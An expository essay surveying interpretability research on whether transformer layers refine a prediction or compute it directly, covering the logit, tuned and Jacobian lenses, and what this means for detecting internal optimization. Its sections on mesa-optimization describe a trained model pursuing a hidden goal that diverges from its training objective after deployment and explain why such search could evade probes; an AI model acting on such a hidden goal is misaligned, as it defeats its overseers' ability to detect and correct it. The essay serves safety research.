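# Iterative refinement and direct computation inside transformers: the evidence and its bearing on internal optimization

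## What refinement, direct computation and internal optimization mean in a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes the sequence through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the layers to improve these predictions. Engineers do not choose the procedure the trained model uses to get from input to output, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

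In iterative refinement, a transformer forms a rough answer early and each layer improves it a little. In direct computation, either the layers do different jobs in a fixed order, so that nothing resembling an answer exists until the end, or a single layer retrieves the answer from stored weights. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because they worry that training might produce a model that runs its own optimization process, choosing among options by a goal that nobody wrote into it. Such a process could well show up as an answer that improves from layer to layer, so evidence of refinement can look like evidence of optimization. How good that evidence is depends on what "refinement" means, and people use the word for several different things.

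### The residual stream and the tools for studying it

For each token position the model keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. In symbols,

h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l)),

where h(l) is the stream as layer l receives it and F_l(h(l)) is the layer update, the vector that the layer adds. The final state is therefore the vector for the input token plus the sum of all the updates. The subscript on F matters: in a standard transformer each layer has its own weights, so F_1 and F_2 are different functions. Looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times, are the exception.

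*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside trained networks, describes a layer as having two parts. The first, the attention module, mainly moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one. It turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of those positions' value vectors. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and often transforms information or retrieves facts. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, usually producing a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (the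 final normalization) and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Researchers study this machinery with probes, ablation and activation patching. A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity from the internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not whether the model uses it. Ablation means removing or neutralizing a component and measuring what changes. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another to see its effect. Many studies measure the change in the output with the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens of p·log(p/q), which is zero when the probabilities p and q agree and grows large when q gives little weight to tokens that p favours.

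*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) recorded the vector passed along each connection between the parts of a two-layer transformer. It then replaced one vector at a time with its average over a batch of inputs and measured the KL divergence from the original output. The connections whose replacement noticeably changed the output formed a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour.

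### Three claims under one name

The additive update equation holds for every standard transformer, whether or not it refines anything. It does make refinement easy to imagine, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces it under the heading "The Residual Stream and Iterative Refinement". *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for writing algorithms into a transformer's weights by hand. In one recipe, the MLP replaces the old value x with f(x) by adding the difference, f(x) − x. More often, hand-written transformers have each layer write only to entries of the vector that are still zero. The transformer then resembles a simple program without loops, in which each line can use all the variables set before it and sets a new one that is never revised.

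So refinement has to be a claim about what the updates do. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, traces the idea to 2017 and 2018 work on residual networks, an older design with the same additive form. Its summary of the idea combines three separate claims: each layer changes the stream to improve the prediction, later layers make up for the errors of earlier ones, and models that repeat the same layers can do as well as deeper models. A model can satisfy one of these claims without the others.

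The readout claim is that intermediate states decode to better and better predictions as the layers progress. For example, a prediction decoded from the residual stream after layer 10 should be better than one decoded after layer 5 and worse than one decoded after layer 20. The claim describes what an observer can extract from each state but leaves open how the model produces the next one.

The correction claim is that each update reduces whatever error the present state has. A layer that corrects errors would have added something different if the state had been different. The claim therefore covers cases that do not arise in an ordinary run, and testing it requires an intervention, or at least some measure of how the update depends on the state.

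The repetition claim is that the layers apply the same operation repeatedly. This is true by construction in a looped transformer, but in a standard one, several layers would each have to learn nearly the same function separately.

Direct computation contrasts with all three. In a short example of its stepwise form, from Yang and colleagues, a transformer decides whether a string of brackets is properly nested. The first attention module computes, at each position, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, divided by the position. For the string "())(" this gives 1, 0, −1/3, 0. The MLP then turns negative values into positive error signals and everything else into zero, giving 0, 0, 1/3, 0. A second attention module averages the signals, and at the last position the average is 1/12. Because this is above zero, the string fails, even though it has as many opening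 brackets as closing ones. Before the last step, the stream holds no tentative verdict for a later step to improve. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that transformers trained on this task learn to simulate the algorithm.

Lookup is the other form of direct computation. An MLP that has stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France can retrieve it in one step. Most real behaviour presumably mixes direct computation with refinement. Balef and colleagues call the view that components have specialized roles the "circuit hypothesis" and describe it and iterative inference as "non-competing". That seems right, because a model could look up a fact in one layer and use the next ten to adjust how strongly it favours that fact over alternatives. It therefore makes sense to ask which description fits a given behaviour in a given stretch of layers.

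### One number computed several ways

Suppose a model has to compute 1/0.6, which is about 1.6667, and one entry of the residual stream holds the current estimate, x, which starts at 1.

Newton's rule for the reciprocal of 0.6 replaces x with x(2 − 0.6x). Starting from x = 1, the drafts are 1.4, 1.624 and 1.6656. The update a layer would have to add is x(1 − 0.6x). The factor 1 − 0.6x is the shortfall, which is zero exactly when x is the right answer. Each step squares the shortfall, so it falls from 0.4 to 0.16, 0.0256 and 0.0007. A transformer layer could compute this update approximately, since the only difficult part is multiplying two values, and the recipes of Yang and colleagues include an MLP that multiplies approximately.

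The same number is also the sum of the infinite series 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, whose terms are the powers of 0.4. Each layer could compute its own term from the input alone (0.4 is 1 − 0.6) and add it to x without using the value of x. The drafts would then be 1.4, 1.56 and 1.624. Decoding the stream after each layer would show an estimate approaching 1.6667 in both cases. Newton's rule gets there faster, but we can't tell from speed which kind of process produced the estimates.

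Changing the draft after the first step shows that the correction claim is true only of Newton's rule, although the readout claim was true of both procedures. If we lower the draft from 1.4 to 1.3, Newton's rule continues with 1.586 and 1.6628, nearly removing the error in two steps. The series continues with 1.46 and 1.524 and never makes up the missing 0.1. If we instead raise the draft to 1.8, above the right answer, Newton's rule brings it down to 1.656, while the series keeps adding, to 1.96 and then 2.024, so every further layer increases the error.

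Even a precise readout of the drafts cannot show whether a procedure corrects errors, as a third procedure demonstrates. Each layer adds the shortfall itself, 1 − 0.6x. Starting from 1, the drafts are 1.4, 1.56 and 1.624, exactly those of the series, yet this procedure does correct errors. If 1.4 is lowered to 1.3, the next drafts are 1.52 and 1.608, so the gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.04 and then 0.016. A fourth procedure shows that repeating an operation is not enough to correct errors. It keeps the latest term of the series in a second entry of the stream, and at each step it multiplies that term by 0.4 and adds the result to x. Every step is the same operation, as in a loop, but a disturbance to x is never corrected.

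For comparison, a direct computation might convert 0.6 to 3/5, invert it to get 5/3, and divide 5 by 3. The table shows how the five procedures respond when each has three steps.

| Procedure | Drafts | With 1.4 lowered to 1.3 | Final value with one step skipped | Effect of reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's rule | 1.4, 1.624, 1.6656 | 1.586, 1.6628 | 1.624, whichever step | None |
| Add the shortfall | 1.4, 1.56, 1.624 | 1.52, 1.608 | 1.56, whichever step | None |
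| Add fixed terms | 1.4, 1.56, 1.624 | 1.46, 1.524 | 1.224, 1.464 or 1.56, depending on the step | Other drafts, same final value |
| Multiply the last term by 0.4 and add | 1.4, 1.56, 1.624 | 1.46, 1.524 | 1.56, whichever step | None |
| Fraction, swap, divide | None before the end | No draft to lower | 0.6, if the swap is missing | Breaks down |

Skipping a step also makes Newton's rule less accurate, since the error after two steps is about forty times the error after three. But one extra step at the end would make up the loss completely, whereas the fixed series without its 0.4 stays 0.4 too low however many later terms follow. Reordering is a weaker test than it looks, because the fixed terms can be added in any order. A model that tolerates shuffled layers may therefore be correcting errors or may only be adding up independent contributions. Shuffling does detect whether one step depends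 on another, as in the swap that needs a fraction to work on.

A model that fails to recover from a large disturbance may still correct smaller errors. Newton's rule, for example, corrects errors only within limits. If the draft is set to 4, the next two values are −1.6 and −4.736, which are increasingly far from the answer. Similarly, an experimenter who heavily disturbs a real model may have pushed its state outside the range in which the correction works.

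### Internal optimization as a further claim

None of this implies that the model optimizes anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an optimizer. It is a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system fits this definition depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but the search for a good design was done by its designer, and the cap itself runs no search. Likewise, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished classifier generally doesn't optimize anything.

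Training is an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. If it produces a model that is also an optimizer, they call the model a mesa-optimizer and its goal the mesa-objective. They worry that the mesa-objective and the training goal can favor the same behavior throughout training and different behavior afterward. In their example, an agent trains on mazes in which every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its behavior would not show which until it met a blue door.

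Internal search in this sense generates candidates, evaluates them and selects among them. Internal optimization is somewhat broader. It covers any process inside the trained model that selects or adjusts something according to how well it meets a criterion the model itself represents. This includes procedures such as gradient descent, which repeatedly change a single candidate. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe that people disagree about whether gradient descent counts as search, and take this as a sign that the concept is confused. They also warn against a looser standard that would count any computation that narrows many possibilities down to a few. An image classifier would meet that standard because it narrows a vast range of pictures to one label, layer by layer, but it is not what people mean by search.

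Computing the reciprocal of 0.6 shows that internal optimization and refinement can occur separately. One layer could produce four candidates, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8. The next could compute how far 0.6 times each candidate is from 1, which gives 0.1, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.08, and later layers could select the candidate with the smallest error, 1.7. This is internal search by any usual definition, but it involves no draft that gets improved and no repeated operation. A decoder looking for a gradually sharpening answer would probably find nothing until the selection. The fixed series, by contrast, produces steadily better estimates without evaluating them against any criterion.

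Newton's rule is a borderline case. Its update includes the shortfall, which measures how badly the draft meets a condition, and changes the draft accordingly. That minimally satisfies the wider definition. It does not satisfy Hubinger and colleagues' definition in any natural reading, because the rule does not compare the draft with any alternative. They say that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that this makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one.

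Changing the goal may be a more useful test than the definition. NicholasKees and janus argue that a general-purpose search must take its target as an input, because it has to work for many targets, so it should be possible to find the target and replace it. In the example, the target is 0.6. Suppose each procedure takes its first step, to 1.4, and an experimenter then patches in 0.8 from another run, so that the right answer becomes 1/0.8 = 1.25. Newton's rule moves toward the new answer, giving 1.232 and then 1.2497. The fixed series now adds powers of 0.2, giving 1.44 and 1.448, and converges to 1.45, which is the answer to neither problem. This intervention tests whether the later computation adjusts the draft to the criterion, which a readout cannot reveal. Passing the test would not show that the process is dangerous or even general, since the version of Newton's rule used here passes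 but can only compute reciprocals.

### Why depth matters for detection

Why would training produce an internal optimizer in the first place? Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons. One is compression. A short program that searches for a way through any maze can replace a long list of turns for each maze, and training tends to favour simpler solutions. The other is variety. Imagine N situations that each need a different policy, and measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of options. Training has P bits to spend. Building a model that can do x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x) of them, and the rest spreads over all N situations. Each situation then receives

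(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. If the cost f rises smoothly and ever more steeply, the best choice is the x at which one more bit of the model's own optimization costs N bits of training. The more varied the world, the more it pays to let the model do the work when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that rests on many questionable simplifications.

Penalizing running time has the opposite effect, because search takes steps and the penalty favours rules of thumb worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect limits on computing time to discourage mesa-optimizers. They expect recurrent networks, which can carry intermediate results forward and continue working on them, to encourage mesa-optimizers. By this reasoning, a standard transformer is less favourable to mesa-optimizers. Information moves only upward through its layers, so a model with 40 layers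 has at most 40 layers' worth of consecutive steps to compute the next token.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post by members of the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, argues from this limit that a model that could do only as many steps of tree search as it has layers would probably do worse than one that used the same layers for good heuristics. A feedforward model also cannot call the same module twice, so an algorithm that repeats a step needs a separate copy of the step in each layer. In the reciprocal example, three rounds of Newton's rule would need three sets of weights, where a loop would store one. The post concludes that we should expect a messy stack of heuristics with search-like elements, not "clean" optimization, meaning a procedure that repeats one simple step or would be easy to write as a short program. Such a model would resemble a chess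 grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on instincts built up over years of calculation but does hardly any calculation in that second.

If the argument holds, there would be no sharp line between models that optimize and models that do not, and no distinct module for an interpretability researcher to find. The post also cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that normally combines a network with an explicit tree search. The network alone reaches a rating of 3055, which the writers put above the best human players. They admit that this cannot settle whether the network simulates moves internally or has merely learned excellent heuristics. They also make testable predictions. Models trained on small optimization problems, on mazes or on chess should not rediscover the textbook algorithms, and a language model should use different circuits for chess and for Go, although one search algorithm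 could serve both. The writers limit their argument to present designs and say that "all of the above arguments have to be rethought" if architectures change fundamentally, for instance by becoming more recurrent, as looped transformers are.

One of several objections in the comments was that networks can pack many functions into the same weights (superposition), so a model might well have room for a copy of a search step in every layer, especially if a general search reduced its errors on many tasks at once. The reply, which was offered as very uncertain, was that a copy still takes room that something else could use. No one gave numbers for either side. The answer probably depends on the size of the step, since a copy of Newton's rule takes almost no room while a copy of a chess evaluation takes a great deal.

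Another objection concerned the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The textbook method, dynamic programming, solves the problem for a large limit using stored answers for smaller ones. The commenter expected a model with more layers than the largest weight to learn exactly this method, and would not be surprised if a shallower model learned an approximate version. On this view, limited depth restricts the size of the problem a model can solve, not the kind of algorithm it can learn. One of the post's writers agreed that finding dynamic programming in a trained model would change their view "quite a bit".

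Commenters also pointed to papers reporting that transformers do something like gradient descent when they learn from examples in the prompt. One mentioned an experiment in which a probe recovered the weights of a linear model from the residual stream, and did so more accurately from later layers. The commenter took this as a sign that the transformer "is iteratively refining its prediction of the weights". By itself, this result supports only the readout claim, because a transformer that added up fixed contributions would show the same improvement across layers.

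NicholasKees and janus also see depth as a constraint. Without shared weights, they note, a network has to learn a search's evaluation function again in each place the search uses it. Their main point is that a capable search would be hard to recognize even if it were there. Good searchers shrink the problem first. Chess masters remember positions in chunks, groups of pieces that commonly stand together, and their memory advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network that compressed its options similarly would represent candidates in its own code, and the more compact the code, the more it would look like noise to an outsider. The candidates may also be something other than solutions. Someone planning a long journey can decide to go to the airport before choosing the destination. A chess player often looks for threats, since any good plan has to deal with them, and an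 experimenter looking for candidate moves would miss that search.

The same post describes how the usual tools can mislead. A probe that seems to read "king safety" from a chess network may instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety. An intervention on one concept tends to disturb others. Experiments also usually test something narrower than the hypothesis. For example, if a linear probe finds no candidates, that shows only that none are present in a form it can read. The post reports no experiments, and a later review comment on *Searching for Search* treats it as preparation for them. If search can be this hard to detect, though, negative results are only weak evidence against it, and it becomes difficult to state what would count against the hypothesis.

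A 2024 follow-up, *Searching for Searching for Search*, is more pessimistic still. It gives a definition of search that covers random trial and selection, gradient descent and binary search, but concludes that the definition is far too broad to help find anything. The post adds that because a forward pass has a fixed number of steps, any open-ended search inside it has to be an approximation made of heuristics, which further blurs the line between search and heuristics. It suggests looking for the parts of a search, such as evaluating an option or modifying it, which have tighter definitions. This is more manageable, but probes have trouble with parts too. In the reciprocal example, the part to look for would be the shortfall, 1 − 0.6x. Because the shortfall is a linear function of x, a linear probe will find it in every procedure that keeps a draft, including the fixed series, where no later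 step uses it.

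## Decoding a prediction at every layer: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The readout claim, that intermediate states decode to better and better predictions, is the easiest of the three to test, because a language model comes with its own decoder, the final normalization and the output matrix. A researcher can apply both after layer 5 instead of after the last layer. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and called the method the logit lens. (A logit is a token's score before the softmax.)

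### The logit lens in GPT-2

If L is the last layer and W the output matrix, the model's output is

softmax(W · norm(h(l) + F_l(h(l)) + … + F_L(h(L)))).

The logit lens drops the updates from layer l onward:

softmax(W · norm(h(l))).

It shows what the model would output if all the remaining layers added nothing.

nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and chooses among 50,257 tokens. Its earliest layers decode to nonsense or to words of roughly the right type. By the middle layers, the token that the model will finally choose is usually near the top of the list, and the later layers mostly reorder the leading candidates. In one passage the model had to continue "an aut", and the guess "oreceptor" gave way to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" the early guess was "million" and the final one a comma, although the text continued with "billion". The guesses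 approach the model's own output, whether or not that output is right.

The logit lens would fail on a model that rotated its vectors at every layer. The rotation would lose no information, but the output matrix would turn the intermediate states into gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Since each layer only adds to the stream, vectors tend to keep the same format unless something in training changes it. Training also penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which favors spreading a change over many layers. Ten steps of 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the penalty, while a single step of 1 adds 1. These reasons would explain a smooth approach to the answer even if no layer detects and corrects errors in an earlier prediction.

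One example did not fit the smooth pattern. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later began the phrase again. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. nostalgebraist found that the first "plasma" was still unusually visible at its own position many layers up. A late layer may have copied the word from there, which would be a lookup with no earlier draft of the answer at the position where the model needed it.

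In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) measured the pattern in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They decoded the residual stream just before each MLP and checked whether its top token matched the model's final choice. For roughly a third of predictions, it already matched in the bottom few layers, and the share rose quickly from layer 10. They describe the early matches as decisions, which may be too strong, because a decoder biased towards "the" will match whenever the final answer is "the".

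Geva and colleagues also decoded each MLP's output separately. Its top token usually differed from the stream's, and adding the output usually left the stream's top token unchanged. When the top token did change, it rarely became the MLP's top token. More often it became a third token, which they call a compromise. They conjecture that the MLP vetoes the leading candidate and so lets another one through. A veto would be a kind of correction if the MLP responded to the candidate it was suppressing, but decoding alone cannot show that it does. They also examined 100 cases in which the last MLP changed the prediction. In 34, the new word was related to the old one, as when "later" became "earlier". In the other 66, it was a distant word, as when "people" became "same", which looks more like replacing the prediction than refining it.

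In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) take the falling error itself as evidence of refinement. They had GPT-2 XL predict the last word of 330 English idioms. At each layer they used the logit lens to compute the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. The median fell at almost every layer, even for idioms that the model got wrong. They call this clear evidence for the "iterative inference hypothesis", which holds that each layer moves the prediction in a direction that lowers the loss. The result is good evidence for the readout claim in this model, but the fixed series for 1/0.6 would pass the same test, because its estimates also improve at every step.

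### Where the logit lens fails

Whether the trajectories are smooth depends on the model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues tried the logit lens on several openly released language models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction at more than half the layers was often the input token, the word the model had just read, instead of a plausible next word.

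The lens was also biased. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gave each token over a large body of text and compared it with the average probability in the model's final output. The KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. A bias of 4 bits means that tokens get, on a logarithmic average, a sixteenth of the probability that the model finally gives them. By the same measure, the outputs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters differ from those of its 12-billion-parameter relative by only 0.0068 bits. (Pythia is a family of open models built for research.)

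Such a bias makes it hard to read the trajectory as a belief that changes with new evidence. If the lens always gives commas too little probability at layer 10, their probability will predictably rise in later layers, whatever the text says, because of the mismatch between decoder and state. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction known in advance, since the agent could have adopted the later belief at once.

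Belrose and colleagues identify several causes of the mismatch. The later layers' updates may be far from zero on average, so leaving them out gives the output matrix a kind of vector it doesn't normally receive. A few entries of the stream vary enormously, and they are spread unevenly across the layers. Even without these entries, the stream's covariance drifts with depth, often changing sharply at the final layer.

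### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens corrects for these mismatches in two steps. The logit lens replaces the missing updates with zero, and the first step is to replace them with a constant vector, b_l, learned separately for each layer. The second is to multiply the state by a learned matrix, A_l, which translates the format of layer l into the format expected at the end. Together they make up an affine map, that is, a linear map plus a constant:

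tuned lens at layer l = softmax(W · norm(A_l h(l) + b_l)).

Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train A_l and b_l to minimize the average KL divergence from the model's final output to the lens's output. They start from the logit lens, with A_l as the identity matrix, and train for 250 steps. Training a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on eight GPUs.

They trained the lens to predict the model's own output rather than the word that actually comes next, so that training would not push the lens to learn facts the model had not learned. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) instead trains its lens on the true answer, in an experiment on sequences with known probabilities, and warns that such a lens may reveal mechanisms the model does not use. Its control lenses, trained on shuffled and random targets, show how much this kind of decoder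 can achieve by itself.

The tuned lens does much better than the logit lens by the standard it is trained on. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens its prediction is spread over, is lower across the models tested, which have up to 20 billion parameters. Perplexity also tends to fall steadily with depth, even in models where the logit lens had revealed little. The tuned lens also removes most of the bias.

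Predictions can also become less accurate as they get closer to the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which the prompt contains worked examples with wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the answers decoded from an early layer were more accurate than the final ones, which were no better than chance. The later layers apparently moved the answer toward the false examples.

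Belrose and colleagues tested whether the layers share a format in which they could keep a common draft of the prediction. They applied the lens trained for one layer to the states of another and recorded the increase in cross-entropy, which they call the transfer penalty. In the largest Pythia model the penalties were low, especially between neighbouring layers, and they grew as the statistical patterns of the two layers diverged (a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity). This gives some support for a shared representation of the prediction, but less than it seems to. A layer that adds a small vector to a large one leaves most of the residual stream unchanged, so the lens from the layer below will still work whatever the new vector does. A single decoder that worked equally well at every layer would be better evidence, but the penalties between distant layers show that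 the tuned lens is not such a decoder.

### Checking that the lens reads what the model uses

A trained decoder can exploit information that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed causal basis extraction, which looks for the directions in the residual stream that matter most to the lens. The influence of a direction v on a function f is

σ(v; f) = average of KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased)),

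where erasing v means setting the state's component along v to its average value in the data. The procedure finds the direction with the most influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then erase each of these directions from the running model and measure how much its real output changes.

At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. Some directions with little influence on the lens did affect the model, since erasing even the least influential directions always changed the model's output somewhat.

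A second experiment tested whether changing the state affects the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the state's components along them with values from another text. They then compared the change in the lens's output with the change in the model's output. The changes would agree if, for example, "dog" became more probable in both. The changes agreed better at later layers than at earlier ones, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

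These tests rule out a lens that reads features the model doesn't use, but they don't show what the model uses the features for. Suppose one direction records that the text is about France. Erasing it will change the lens's guess and the model's output, probably in the same way, because both depend on the topic. But a later layer might use that direction to look up "Paris" without reading or adjusting an earlier guess. An appendix to the same paper compares the updates with the gradient of the loss, which bears more directly on whether layers correct earlier guesses.

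### Guess, then refine

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026) gives the most detailed account of refinement based on the tuned lens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B passages from Wikipedia cut off at random points and recorded the top token at every layer. They sorted the tokens by frequency. The ten most common, such as "the" and the comma, make up about a quarter of the corpus.

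In Pythia-6.9B, these ten tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. The final output differed from roughly 80% of these common first-layer guesses and from almost all of the rarer ones. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". On their account, common words are the best guesses at first because the early layers have little information about the context. Later layers replace these guesses as attention brings in information and the middle MLPs supply stored facts.

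They also traced the layer at which different tokens emerge. When the final token was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B recalled a fact three tokens long, the first token emerged at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. This makes sense, because few continuations are likely after "New York".

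Of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the multiple-choice ones bear most directly on the question of search. The tests included MMLU, which has exam questions with options A to D, and SST, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt began with four solved examples. All the valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the model, then competed with one another in the second half. On MMLU the leading letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers, while on SST "positive" led on average until the last layer. The researchers describe the model as collecting the options first and then reasoning between them.

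To test this without the lens, they used activation patching. They ran Pythia-6.9B on an SST question, copied the state at the answer position after some layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. With patches at early layers, the model still answered with one of the MMLU letters, but with patches at later layers it answered with an SST label, "positive" or "negative". The switch came at about the layer where, according to the lens, the valid options had filled the top ranks. The same held for GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B the lens put the transition too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked among the top tokens.

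This is good causal evidence that something changes in the middle of the model. After an early patch, the remaining layers can still read the exam question at the other positions and recover the right kind of answer, but after a late patch they no longer do. The experiment therefore detects when the answer position has taken in the information that fixes the kind of answer. It does not establish that the model compares the options afterwards, because a model that computed "positive" in a single step at layer 15 and carried it through the later layers would also give SST answers after a late patch.

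### How much of the guess belongs to the decoder

If a state contains no information about the next word, a decoder trained to match the model's final output minimizes its loss by giving each token its average probability. Its top guess will then always be "the" or a comma, even though nothing in the state represents that guess. If a layer holds a little information, the decoder will produce a mixture of this default and something more specific. The pattern in the first layers of Pythia-6.9B is what one would expect from such a decoder, whether or not the model makes guesses.

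The two lenses give different early guesses. When Gupta and colleagues decoded the same layers with the logit lens, most of the guesses were rare words. They reasonably attribute this to the known failures of the logit lens. Still, the claim that early layers predict common words depends on the trained part of the decoder.

Training also lets a lens do some of the later layers' computation. Suppose the model that sums the fixed series only has to find the reciprocals of 0.9 and 0.6. After one step its drafts are 1.1 and 1.4, and the answers are 1.111 and 1.667. The affine map 1.852x − 0.926 turns both drafts into the answers (to three decimal places), so a tuned lens would show the computation as finished after its first step. With more varied inputs the fit would be worse, but the lens would still add its own estimate of what is missing from the draft.

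A trained decoder will make even a purely stepwise computation look like refinement. The small transformer described earlier checks the nesting of brackets with a count, error signals and an average. Of the sixteen possible strings of four brackets, two are properly nested. Suppose we train a separate affine decoder after each step to predict the verdict from the vector at the last position, with all sixteen strings equally likely. At the start, that vector holds only the last bracket, and the best decoder has a loss of about 0.41 bits. The loss falls to 0.36 after the count, 0.17 after the error signals and zero after the average.

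The decoder's predictions can change from step to step even though the vector contains no verdict for any step to revise. After the count, the decoder gives "((()" a 56% chance of being nested, but it no longer predicts this one step later. It then gives ")(()" a probability of two thirds until the last step. Someone who saw only these outputs would describe a model that guesses, revises its guesses and settles on an answer. A similar pattern should appear in an image classifier that detects edges, then curves, then eyes, then faces, because each useful stage makes the label easier to predict.

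*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives direct evidence that the decoder supplies the early guesses. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the matrix of the tuned lens was practically the identity, and without the learned constant, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave nearly the same outputs. The constant is the same for every input, so almost none of the tuned lens's advantage in these layers came from the text being read. The measurement would be worth repeating on Pythia-6.9B, a much smaller model.

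The same study introduced another decoder, the Jacobian lens. Its matrix contains no fitted guess about the output. It is the average effect that a small change in the state at layer l has on the final state at the same position or a later one:

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_l(t), for t′ ≥ t,

where t and t′ are token positions and the average runs over about a thousand texts. The lens then applies the usual normalization and output matrix to J_l h. It brings up words that the state is disposed to make the model say at some point, which need not be the next word.

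The choice of lens can change what kind of computation a model appears to perform. In one question, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens decoded a sequence of different steps across the layers, first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens decoded "red" from 38% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens picks up early signals of what type of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that type. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps best and the tuned lens worst. On the multi-step questions, removing the directions found by the Jacobian lens also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those found by the other lenses.

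The Jacobian lens may not always be better. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes tests in which the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The difference may depend partly on what the lens is used for. Gurnee and colleagues found their lens the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and they consider that an advantage because they designed it to find something else.

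### Do the replies answer the objection?

Gupta and colleagues anticipated that the tuned lens might favour common words. They point out that its average probability for each token closely matches the average in the final output, and conclude that it gives common words no extra weight. But a decoder that ignored its input and always returned the average probabilities would match perfectly. They also argue that a bias in training should affect all layers, because the same loss trains every lens, and that common words dominate only the early layers. But a lens that defaulted to common words would also produce this pattern, because later states hold more information and the decoder would rely less on its default.

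Gupta and colleagues found stronger evidence by retraining the lens on Pythia-6.9B. They reduced the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it affected training as little as a much rarer word would. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers. This counts against the idea that the loss just favours the most frequent words. It may not rule out that the decoder supplies "the" as a default, because the lens still learned from similar words such as "a", and raising their scores could also raise the score of "the". Training on shuffled targets, or removing the learned constant, would test this more directly.

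The early-exit experiments, which stop at an intermediate layer and use its prediction, don't independently check the tuned-lens results because they use the tuned lens to get that prediction. At layer 10, the top guess was almost twice as likely to match the final output when that output was punctuation or a function word (a determiner or preposition) as when it was a noun, verb or adjective. A bias toward common tokens could produce this difference, since a decoder that always answered "the" would match every time the final token was "the" and never when it was a noun. The same bias could explain much of why determiners seem to be ready by layer 5. It cannot so easily explain the order in which the tokens of a recalled fact emerge, because the second and third words of a name are seldom among the most common tokens.

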